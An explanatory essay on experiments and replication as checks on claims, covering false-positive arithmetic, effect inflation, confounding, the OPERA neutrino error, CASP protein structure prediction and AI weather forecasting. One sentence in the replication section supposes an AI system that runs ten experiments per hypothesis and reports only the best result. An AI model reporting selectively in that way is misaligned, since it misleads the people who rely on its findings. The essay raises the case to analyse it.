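# Experiments and replication as checks on scientific claims, including claims made by AI

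## What an experiment can show, and how often it misleads

Scientists check claims about the world by experiment, and they check experiments by repeating them. Both checks can give the wrong answer. An experiment can come out positive when the claim is false, or negative when it is true. A result therefore changes the probability that the claim is true, sometimes a lot and sometimes hardly at all, but does not settle the claim as a proof settles a theorem. A fairly simple calculation shows how large the change is.

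Mathematics has a much stricter check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts or rejects every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, calls such a program a sound, deterministic verifier, meaning that it passes only valid proofs and gives the same verdict every time. Readers therefore don't have to trust the proof's author, but people still have to judge the assumptions that every proof starts from. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a system in which an AI derives results in Lean while a human researcher approves or rejects each assumption the AI adds. Lean can confirm that a conclusion about a protein follows from ten assumptions about that protein, but testing whether those assumptions hold requires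 laboratory experiments.

This difference matters for the oversight of AI. An AI scientist is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, plans or analyses experiments, or does all of these. Such systems can produce claims faster than people can examine them, and good writing is a poor guide to which claims are right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that AI generates plausible claims, but their reliability has to be established by checking, which takes more than reading the document. With a proof checker, people can accept a theorem from a system they neither understand nor trust. For a claim about a drug or a material, the nearest equivalent is an experiment. Ding and colleagues rank executable tests and physical experiments just below formal proof as checks, and put human judgment and the opinion of another model near the bottom. This ranking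 is only relative, so it doesn't show how often experiments are wrong.

### Three ways to repeat a study

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three terms. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with a different reasonable analysis. Replicability means getting a similar result by testing the same question with new data. Researchers have used these terms loosely. Even the Center, a non-profit that runs large replication projects, gave the name "Reproducibility projects" to some that collected new data.

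Each kind of check catches different mistakes. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the reasons reproduction fails. Reproduction also needs materials that authors often don't share. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working AI research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

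A reproducible result can still depend on one analyst's choices, such as which participants to exclude or which variables to adjust for. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims, and about a quarter of the reanalyses did not reach the original conclusion. A result that holds up under every reasonable analysis can still be an accident of one sample, and detecting that requires new data.

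To judge whether a replication found a "similar" result, researchers must first define "similar". *Evaluation of replication success* lists several rival criteria and reports no consensus on which is best. One criterion, for example, is that both studies find a significant effect in the same direction. Another is that the original effect lies within the new one's margin of error.

### How likely a positive result is to be true

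The calculation needs three numbers. The first is the significance threshold, which is the accepted chance, usually 5%, of a positive result when there is no effect. The second is statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power rises with the number of subjects and with the effect size, which is how large a measured difference or association is, not how certain it is. The third is the prior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis was before the test.

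Take 1,000 hypotheses of which 10% are true, and test each one once with 80% power and a 5% threshold. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 give a positive result. Of the 900 false ones, 5% do so by chance, which makes 45. There are 125 positive results and 80 of them are true, or 64%. This share is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

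Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, using a 5% significance threshold. With 80% power, the studies detect 80 of the true hypotheses and produce 45 false positives, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. That is about seven times the 5% a reader might infer from the threshold. With 20% power, the studies detect only 20 of the true hypotheses and still produce 45 false positives, so about 69% of the positive results are wrong. Small studies miss more real effects, as most people expect, but their positive results are also less likely to be true.

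The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this argument famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), which added two complications. One is bias, which he models as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive because of choices in design, analysis or reporting. The other is competition. If many teams test the same hypothesis and only a team with a positive result reports it, false positives become more common. Adding both to the example of 1,000 hypotheses gives the following results.

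| Conditions | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, no bias, one team | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% power, no bias, one team | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% power, 10% bias, one team | 82 | 131 | 39% |
| 80% power, no bias, ten teams, any positive counts | 100 | 361 | 22% |

Even without competition, one laboratory or AI system would do the same damage as in the last row if it ran ten experiments on each hypothesis and reported only the best.

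The prior matters most when it is tiny. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten influence schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just crosses the 5% threshold has only about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten, up from about 1 in 10,000 before the study. Early genetic findings did replicate poorly. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases that had each been studied three or more times, of which six replicated consistently.

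Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response published in the same journal, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but disputed that this model proves the claim in Ioannidis's title. They called the proof partly circular because the model lowers the evidential value of every study so much that hardly any could score well. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his own examples put the probability that a finding is true anywhere from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of research, and that his equations work with any significance threshold. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* takes up another criticism of the framework, that it sorts hypotheses into true and false while real effects come in all sizes.

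The two sides agreed on the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. Nobody has directly measured how many hypotheses in a field are true before anyone tests them, so the formula is much better for showing what makes findings more or less credible than for estimating what fraction of a literature is false.

### What a second test adds

Suppose researchers repeat all 125 positive studies with new data, again with 80% power. This time, 64 of the 80 true findings succeed again, as do about two of the 45 false ones. A claim that passes both tests is about 97% likely to be true. Moonesinghe and colleagues made this benefit of replication the point of their reply to Ioannidis.

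Failing the second test is less informative. Sixteen of the true findings and about 43 of the false ones fail it, so a claim that passed once and then failed still has about a 27% probability of being true, which is higher than the 10% it started with.

A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the study's power divided by its significance threshold, here 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. A negative result multiplies them by the chance of missing a real effect divided by the chance of correctly finding nothing, here 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or roughly a fifth. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure at these settings, and only more power changes that. If the second study has 99% power, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 64% to below 2%. If it has 20% power, a failure lowers it only to 60%, and the people who ran the study have learned almost nothing.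 A report that a claim failed to replicate can't be interpreted unless it also states how large an effect the replication could have detected.

### Why published effects shrink

Replications also tend to find smaller effects than the original studies, even when they succeed. Selection alone can produce this pattern, without any misconduct.

Suppose that a treatment has a true effect of one unit, and that the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a study's estimate, is also one unit. To pass the 5% threshold, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. About one study in six will pass, and each of those will report an effect at least 1.96 times as large as the real one or, occasionally, an effect in the wrong direction. If journals print only the significant studies, the printed effect will be about double the true one or more, even if every team worked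 honestly. Equally honest repetitions will give an average estimate of one unit. This is an example of what statisticians call regression to the mean. An unusually high measurement is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement.

The inflation gets worse as power falls. Simulations had suggested this, and *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proved it. The size of the inflation in practice depends on how much power real studies have. For medicine, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used the spread of results from 23,747 randomised trials to estimate the spread of true effects, and put the median power at 13%. A significant result from a trial with that power overstates the effect by an expected factor of 2.9.

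People who plan trials usually aim for 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit large enough to matter to patients. Most treatments turn out to do less than that, and the trials have low power to detect the smaller true effect. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that the planners were incompetent.

An inflated first estimate can also make the study meant to check it too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives an example. A small trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that patients on the drug suffer the bad outcome at 65% of the rate of the other patients. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this. But the true hazard ratio is 0.92, a small benefit that 500 patients are far too few to detect reliably. The second trial finds no effect, and everyone concludes that the first was wrong to report a benefit.

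For these reasons, it is normal for effects to shrink somewhat when studies are repeated. Across the 164 papers covered by *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. The researchers expected part of this drop simply because they had picked only positive claims to repeat.

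### Errors that survive repetition

The errors discussed so far are due to chance and average out over repeated experiments, but an error built into the method does not. Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, give the example of a common test that tracks the activity of cells by having them make a fluorescent protein. If the compound under study is itself fluorescent, every laboratory that runs the test will detect activity that is not there.

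Suppose that 20 of the 45 false positives in the earlier calculation came from a flaw of this kind and the other 25 from chance. In a second round with the same method, 64 true findings would pass, along with all 20 false positives caused by the flaw and about one of those caused by chance. A claim that passed both rounds would then be about 75% likely to be true, compared with 97% if the errors were independent. A third success with the same method would not raise that probability.

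Studies that observe people without assigning them a treatment most often share the error of confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating or hiding an association. Hormone therapy after the menopause is the standard example. By 1998 there were enough observational studies to pool their results in a meta-analysis. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that it found women who took combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who did not, with a 95% confidence interval (the margin of error) from 0.53 to 0.84. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial in more than 16,000 women, instead found a higher risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 and an interval from 1.02 to 1.63, which does not overlap the earlier one.

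*Coronary Artery Disease in Women* explains that women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier than women who did not, to exercise more and to see doctors more often. Any of these differences could have lowered their risk of heart disease even if the hormones had no effect. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so such differences between the groups arise only by chance. Pooling observational studies that share a bias does not remove it, but does narrow the margin of error, which makes a wrong answer look more certain.

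Confounding may not be the whole explanation. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found that women in the randomised trials were older and had more underlying disease than women in the observational studies, and that effects varied with when treatment began. Differences between the women may partly explain why the two kinds of study produced different results.

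### What a failed test refutes

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Critics suspected that the beam's long pulses had distorted the timing. The team repeated the measurement without relying on the earlier statistical method, and in November it reported twenty more neutrinos that had arrived 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of 10 billionths. Judged by statistical significance, this was a successful replication. In February 2012, according to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012), news came that the team had found two possible faults in its timing equipment.

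*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) describes the faults, which were a badly connected cable that delayed a signal by 73 billionths of a second and a miscalibrated clock. Part of the evidence came from a second detector in the same laboratory. Physicists compared the times at which the two detectors recorded the same particle from a cosmic ray. Only about two such particles a week crossed both detectors, so the comparison took months. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a paper first posted in 2011, gives a speed compatible with that of light.

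The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had described the general problem a century earlier. A hypothesis predicts an observation only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem contrasts this with proof by contradiction in mathematics, which he says experimenters like to think they are imitating. His example is Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's particle theory of light implied the opposite, but only given his assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the particles. A determined physicist could have given up those assumptions and still held that light consists of particles.

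Scientists are sometimes right to rescue a theory from a failed prediction by changing another assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and supposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's departure from its predicted orbit the same way, with a planet they named Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and general relativity eventually replaced it.

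Replications run into the same difficulty, because no study repeats another exactly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that showed people Barack Obama, then the president. A new version could use Obama again or whoever is president now. The paper concludes that calling a study a replication is already a theoretical commitment about which features matter. If the result differs, the original researchers can blame the changed feature, and they may be right.

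Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory is more like a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart, than a watchmaker, who can take apart the watch. In the end, OPERA's problem was like the watchmaker's, because people could test the cable and the clock separately. Where that is impossible, the best remedy is what Munafò and Davey Smith call triangulation, which means using several methods with unrelated weaknesses to answer the same question. If the methods agree, an artefact is a less likely explanation, because each method would have to produce a different one.

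### Five properties of an empirical check

All this makes it harder for AI systems to learn from experiments. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argue that such systems have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. In mathematics and program search, a machine can check a candidate solution with very few resources, often as soon as it exists. Programs that propose and score candidates in bulk have therefore tightened the known bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that this reverses the usual situation in machine learning, where making a prediction takes more resources than checking it.

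Noise alone would often mislead an AI scientist that received a reward for every positive result. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 45 of its 125 rewards would be for false positives. At 20% power, 45 of its 65 rewards would be for false positives, so it would learn mostly from results produced by chance.

Five properties determine how far an empirical check falls short of a proof checker. Cost is the money, materials and skilled labour that one test requires, and it limits how many claims people can test. Delay is the time between making a claim and learning the result. Noise is the chance that a single test gives the wrong answer through bad luck, which more data or repetition can reduce. Shared bias is error common to all the available tests, such as the error caused by the habits of the women who took hormones, and more tests of the same kind don't reduce it. The last property is the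 distance between what the experimenters measure and what they claim, which is short when a laboratory determines a molecule's shape to check a prediction of that shape, and long when it measures the response of cells in a dish to check a claim that a drug will help patients.

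## Blind protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that heavily influences what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape takes an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein and combine images of many copies. Either method can take months or years for one protein.

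The protein folding problem is the task of computing a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes an online conference in December 2020 where hundreds of researchers learned that an AI system had largely solved the problem. They believed the result because of how they had tested it.

### How the contest works

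The test was the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have determined, or soon will, before making them public. The organisers release each protein's amino acid sequence, and research groups predict its structure, submitting up to five models per protein. Once the experimental structure is available, independent assessors compare the models with it, without knowing which group made which model.

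CASP17, the 2026 round, released targets from late April to the end of July, and the assessors had until October to evaluate the models. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge, and tells participants not to contact them directly. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, the contest's own centre now runs the standard scoring calculations even for newer categories such as RNA, which leaves the assessors free to interpret the scores.

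Blind prediction tests depend on experimenters willing to share unpublished work. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries suggested 103 structures for CASP16, held in 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), reports that assessors used 101 targets and that 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 submissions.

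The secrecy matters because nobody can tune a prediction method to unpublished structures. Builders try out their methods on known structures and keep the changes that help. After enough rounds of this, a method may fit those structures well but do badly on others, and its builders may not realise it.

### Scoring a shape

To compare a model with an experimental structure, a program lays one over the other and measures how far each amino acid is from where it should be. It uses one carbon atom per amino acid as the marker, and it measures in ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring markers along the chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. The program finds the largest percentage of markers that it can bring within 1 ångström of their correct positions, and does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The main score, GDT_TS (for "global distance test, total score"), is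 the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

If a protein has 100 amino acids and a prediction puts 60 of them within 1 ångström of the right place, 80 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) ÷ 4, or 82. A perfect match scores 100, and structural biologists informally treat a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment.

A single average can mislead. A model of a protein with two equal halves joined by a hinge might have each half exactly right but set the hinge at the wrong angle. The program can line up only one half at a time, so the model scores about 50, the same as a model with one half completely wrong. Assessors therefore divide some proteins into "evaluation units". Most units are single domains, compact stretches of the chain that fold largely on their own. Assessors keep two domains together only if most groups predicted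 their relative position correctly.

That rule probably hides very little, even though it excludes from the score the angles that most groups got wrong. Of the 54 single-protein units that Kryshtafovych and colleagues analysed for 2024, 42 were complete proteins. Where assessors had divided a protein, all but two of the joints were probably flexible, in which case there was no single correct angle to predict.

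### AlphaFold 2 and the plateau after it

For a long time, scores hardly changed on the hardest targets, proteins with no known relative whose structure could serve as a guide. According to a chart published in 2020 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the best group's median score on these targets was around 40 or lower in most rounds from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all single proteins in the 2020 round, the best models had a median score above 90.

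According to PDB-101's *Exploring Structural Biology with Computed Structure Models (CSMs)*, AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their results. To predict a new protein's structure, it also uses the aligned sequences of related proteins from many species. If a change at one position in the chain tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. Enough such clues greatly narrow the range of possible shapes.

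Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that scores have leveled off because, for most proteins, the models already agree with the experimental structures about as well as experimental error allows. Scores are still improving at the bottom of the range, where there are fewer bad models than before. Large size now seems to be the main obstacle. Of the 21 units whose best model scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

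Yuan and colleagues found that the groups in CASP16 collectively predicted the correct fold, or overall arrangement of the chain, for all the single-protein units. For the most difficult units, this finding rests on the best model that anyone submitted, and a biologist with one program and no experimental structure to check against would sometimes have done worse. But for most units nearly every group produced a good model, so the result does not come from picking lucky entries from many.

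### Where prediction still fails

Predictions are much less accurate for proteins attached to other molecules, which is how many proteins work. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets are particularly difficult because AlphaFold uses signs that two positions evolved together, and an antibody has no shared evolutionary history with the molecule it binds. The group that did best on these complexes in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older technique that uses physics to fit two molecules together, but still scored poorly on three of the eight.

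The methods that worked for proteins have so far not worked as well for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. Where no related structure was available as a template, almost every model was poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Models usually got the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right and the unusual ones wrong. In one target, the closest model had none of the six unusual pairs that experimenters had observed and included one that does not exist. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

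Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, supplied 228 structures of proteins bound to ligands, small molecules that attach to proteins as most drugs do. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a comparison, placed the ligands more accurately than any competing group. These structures were fairly easy to predict, however, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already contained some of them with other ligands attached. A chemist also can't tell from a ligand's position how tightly it binds, and Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, call predictions of binding strength "totally unreliable".

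Proteins that take more than one shape are also hard to predict. One CASP16 target was a piece of a bird virus protein that experimenters had cut shorter than any natural version. In the experiment, the cut end folded back and joined a flat sheet of strands. Most models instead showed it sticking out as a long helix, which is probably its shape in the full-length protein. Yuan and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold and related models respond too little when a sequence is shortened.

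The organisers designed CASP17 around these failures. They gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category, and a mid-season count from CASP (2026) lists more RNA targets (35) than newly released protein targets (31). On 30 November 2026, the day the conference opened, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes.

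The announcement gives rankings without scores. A team can win the antibody category while getting most of the antibodies wrong if every other team does worse. Judging whether CASP17 ended the plateau requires the assessors' scores, which the organisers had scheduled for release the day before the conference, with journal papers to follow.

### Producing a good model and recognising it

Some of the remaining errors come from choosing badly among models, and outside a contest an accurate model is of little use if nobody can identify it. For almost every ligand target in 2024, at least one group submitted an accurate model, but most individual methods had many poor results. The organisers also gave participants about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the protein targets, to test whether they could find the good ones. This generally did not produce better predictions, though it helped some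 of the weaker groups. Yuan and colleagues call the ranking of models a persistent weakness across most groups.

AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of each amino acid's position in a model, and CASP tests such estimates blind, along with the predicted structures. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found the estimates in DeepMind's public database of predictions notably accurate. The estimates matter because CASP checks about a hundred structures per round, while biologists rely on predictions for millions of proteins that no laboratory has examined. But an estimate can correctly identify an unreliable stretch of the chain and still be too coarse to distinguish between two models of similar quality.

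General-purpose AI agents have the same difficulty. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave CASP16 targets to twelve coding agents, AI models that write and run their own programs. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use AlphaFold or any other auxiliary neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure. When a search found no relative, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

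Zheng and colleagues also looked at how well an agent could pick the better of two attempts from the same session. The natural way to do this is to estimate the energy of each predicted structure, since a protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. Rosetta, an established modelling program, makes such estimates, as do force fields, which are formulas for the forces between atoms. Feedback from these tools was barely better than guessing, so an agent could keep producing new attempts without reliably knowing whether it was getting closer to the correct structure.

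The paper concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. Its results fit a more modest conclusion, that the agents are good at finding a related structure and adapting it. The test was also not blind, because experimenters had solved these structures two years earlier and they could have been in an AI model's training data. The best agent scored low without databases, which suggests that it had not memorised many of them.

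Memorisation is a bigger concern with older targets. Frontier models have beaten the best automated methods from early CASP rounds under the conditions of the time, but the answers to those rounds have been public for decades. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that such models remember more than they work out. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, shows one way to separate recall from reasoning. Tu gave models the beginning of a little-studied protein and had them predict the next amino acid, which only the latest Claude models could do. To check for memorised answers, Tu and a collaborator added 56 proteins that first became public after the models' training ended and had no close earlier relative. The Claude models could still predict them. This tested sequences, not structures, but anyone can use the same method to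 restore some of the blindness that a public benchmark loses.

### Why the verdict was hard to dispute

In 2020, everyone in CASP had accepted what would count as the right answer before any group submitted a model. The assessors, who had no stake in who won, used a formula to calculate each model's distance from the target's measured structure. Replication researchers, as described above, still disagree about when two results are "similar".

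Luck was also a much less likely explanation than in an experiment judged by the usual 5% threshold. A chain of 100 amino acids could fold in so many ways that a random guess has practically no chance of scoring 90 on even one protein, and AlphaFold 2 scored about that on dozens of unrelated proteins. The limit of five models per target stops a group from submitting thousands of guesses and taking credit for the best. Assessors can also count only a group's first model, which narrowed the lead of the top teams on protein complexes in 2024.

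CASP is also cheap to run, because it uses structures that laboratories were already determining for their own research. Determining a hundred structures is expensive, but for CASP the laboratories only have to wait before publishing. Few other fields can copy this arrangement. The answers come within months of the predictions.

AlphaFold's success depended on still more work by experimenters. The Protein Data Bank dates from 1971, and by 2020 it held well over 100,000 structures in a common format that anyone could download. Without it, AlphaFold would have had little to train on. Researchers need data like this as well as a clear way to check whether they have succeeded. RNA structure prediction has been part of the same blind contest, with the same kind of score, since 2022, and the results are still poor.

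### Errors in the answer key

Some experimental structures are wrong in places. Yuan and colleagues found that models agreed less well with experimental structures that broke more known rules of chemistry, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from experimental error. In CASP16, a comparison with the models led an assessor to suggest possible corrections to three experimental structures. This is a mild form of Duhem's problem, because predictions are now so good that when they disagree with a measurement, it is no longer safe to assume the measurement is right.

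A predicted protein structure can differ from the experimental one without either being wrong. In a crystal, protein molecules press against their neighbours, which can push a loop into a position it wouldn't take in a cell. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* found that models and experiments tended to differ at such contacts and in the more mobile parts of the protein, and advised against automatically counting these differences as prediction errors. A distortion that appears in both the prediction and the experiment is harder to detect. AlphaFold was trained mostly on crystal structures, so it may have learned some of the distortions that crystals cause. A model that reproduced such a distortion would get a better score for it, and more crystal structures would not expose the error.

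CASP can also use only proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. Proteins that stay floppy, or that nobody can crystallise or freeze in a usable form, rarely become targets, so a high average score is weak evidence of how well a method predicts them.

Even a perfect model describes only a protein's shape, not what the protein does in the cell or what would happen if a drug blocked it. A chemist with a correct structure still has to find a molecule that binds tightly to the protein, and current methods cannot reliably predict which molecules will. Clinical trials must then test whether the molecule helps patients.

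## Weather forecasts and climate projections

Protein modellers can use CASP to check their predictions against about a hundred new answers every two years. Weather forecasters can check theirs within days, thousands of times a year. A climate projection is an estimate of how average weather will change over decades, so the people who make one may retire before anyone can check it. There is also only one planet to check it against, and the outcome depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in the meantime.

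Weather forecasts and climate projections share much of their physics. Traditional weather models and climate models both divide the atmosphere into a grid and use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each cell changes from one moment to the next. For anything smaller than a cell, such as most clouds, both use approximate formulas with adjustable numbers. Because of this overlap, a good record in weather forecasting can seem like evidence for climate projections.

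### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters usually score forecasts of quantities such as temperature by their root-mean-square error. They take the difference between forecast and observation at each point, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. If a forecast is wrong by 1 °C at three places and by 5 °C at a fourth, the average error is 2 °C but the root-mean-square error is about 2.6 °C, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

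Root-mean-square error favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town, and the wind there will blow at 30 metres per second if it hits and 10 if it misses. A forecast of 20 is wrong by 10 either way, so its root-mean-square error is 10. A forecast of 30 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, which gives an error of about 14. The forecast of 20 has the best expected score, even though the wind will not blow at that speed in either case.

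A second score, the anomaly correlation, removes the credit a forecast would get for showing that the Sahara is hotter than Siberia. Forecasters subtract the normal value for each place and season from both the forecast and the observation, then correlate the two maps of departures from normal. A perfect match scores 1. According to ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a forecast stops being useful for placing large weather systems once the correlation falls below 0.6. A single run of ECMWF's physics-based model typically drops below that level on day eight or nine. The average of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, stays useful until about day ten.

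An ensemble also gives probabilities. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the forecaster can announce a 30% chance. The standard score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on five days as 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and it rains only on the first two. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.062. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 50% every day would score 0.25.

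In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for announcing that rain is certain.

A forecast may score well only because the weather was easy to predict. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Forecasters therefore calculate skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no expertise to make. The reference may be climatology (the long-run frequency for the place and season) or persistence (the assumption that today's weather will continue).

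skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the reference)

In the five-day example, a reference forecast of 40% every day would score 0.24, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.062 ÷ 0.24, or 0.74. Zero means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse. Brier's own example used ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 against 0.42 for the best constant forecast, for a skill of 0.55. (He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones, but the skill is the same.)

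### How AI weather models won acceptance

These scores were already routine when Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) presented GraphCast, a neural network from Google that forecasts the weather without solving physical equations. They trained it on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics-based model. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own output. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

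Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, after its training data ended. It had a lower root-mean-square error than HRES, then ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. This advantage might have come only from blurring, since GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error and its forecasts became blurry at longer range. To check, they blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave each its best score. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of the combinations.

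A single blurry forecast gives little information about risk, and Google's next model produced ensembles of forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) reported in *GenCast* that the model had more skill than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Such percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that predicts the pressure correctly on day four will probably also predict the wind correctly on day five. Both tests also used archived weather, which leaves some room for tuning a method to known answers.

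Live forecasting removes that room, for the same reason that CASP's unpublished structures do. ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), went into operational use on 25 February 2025, according to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026). That was a little over two years after the GraphCast paper. An ensemble version followed in July, to run alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors were 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based system's for most variables. A second version went live in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Brightband's public *Operational WeatherBench* now ranks AI and physics-based models daily.

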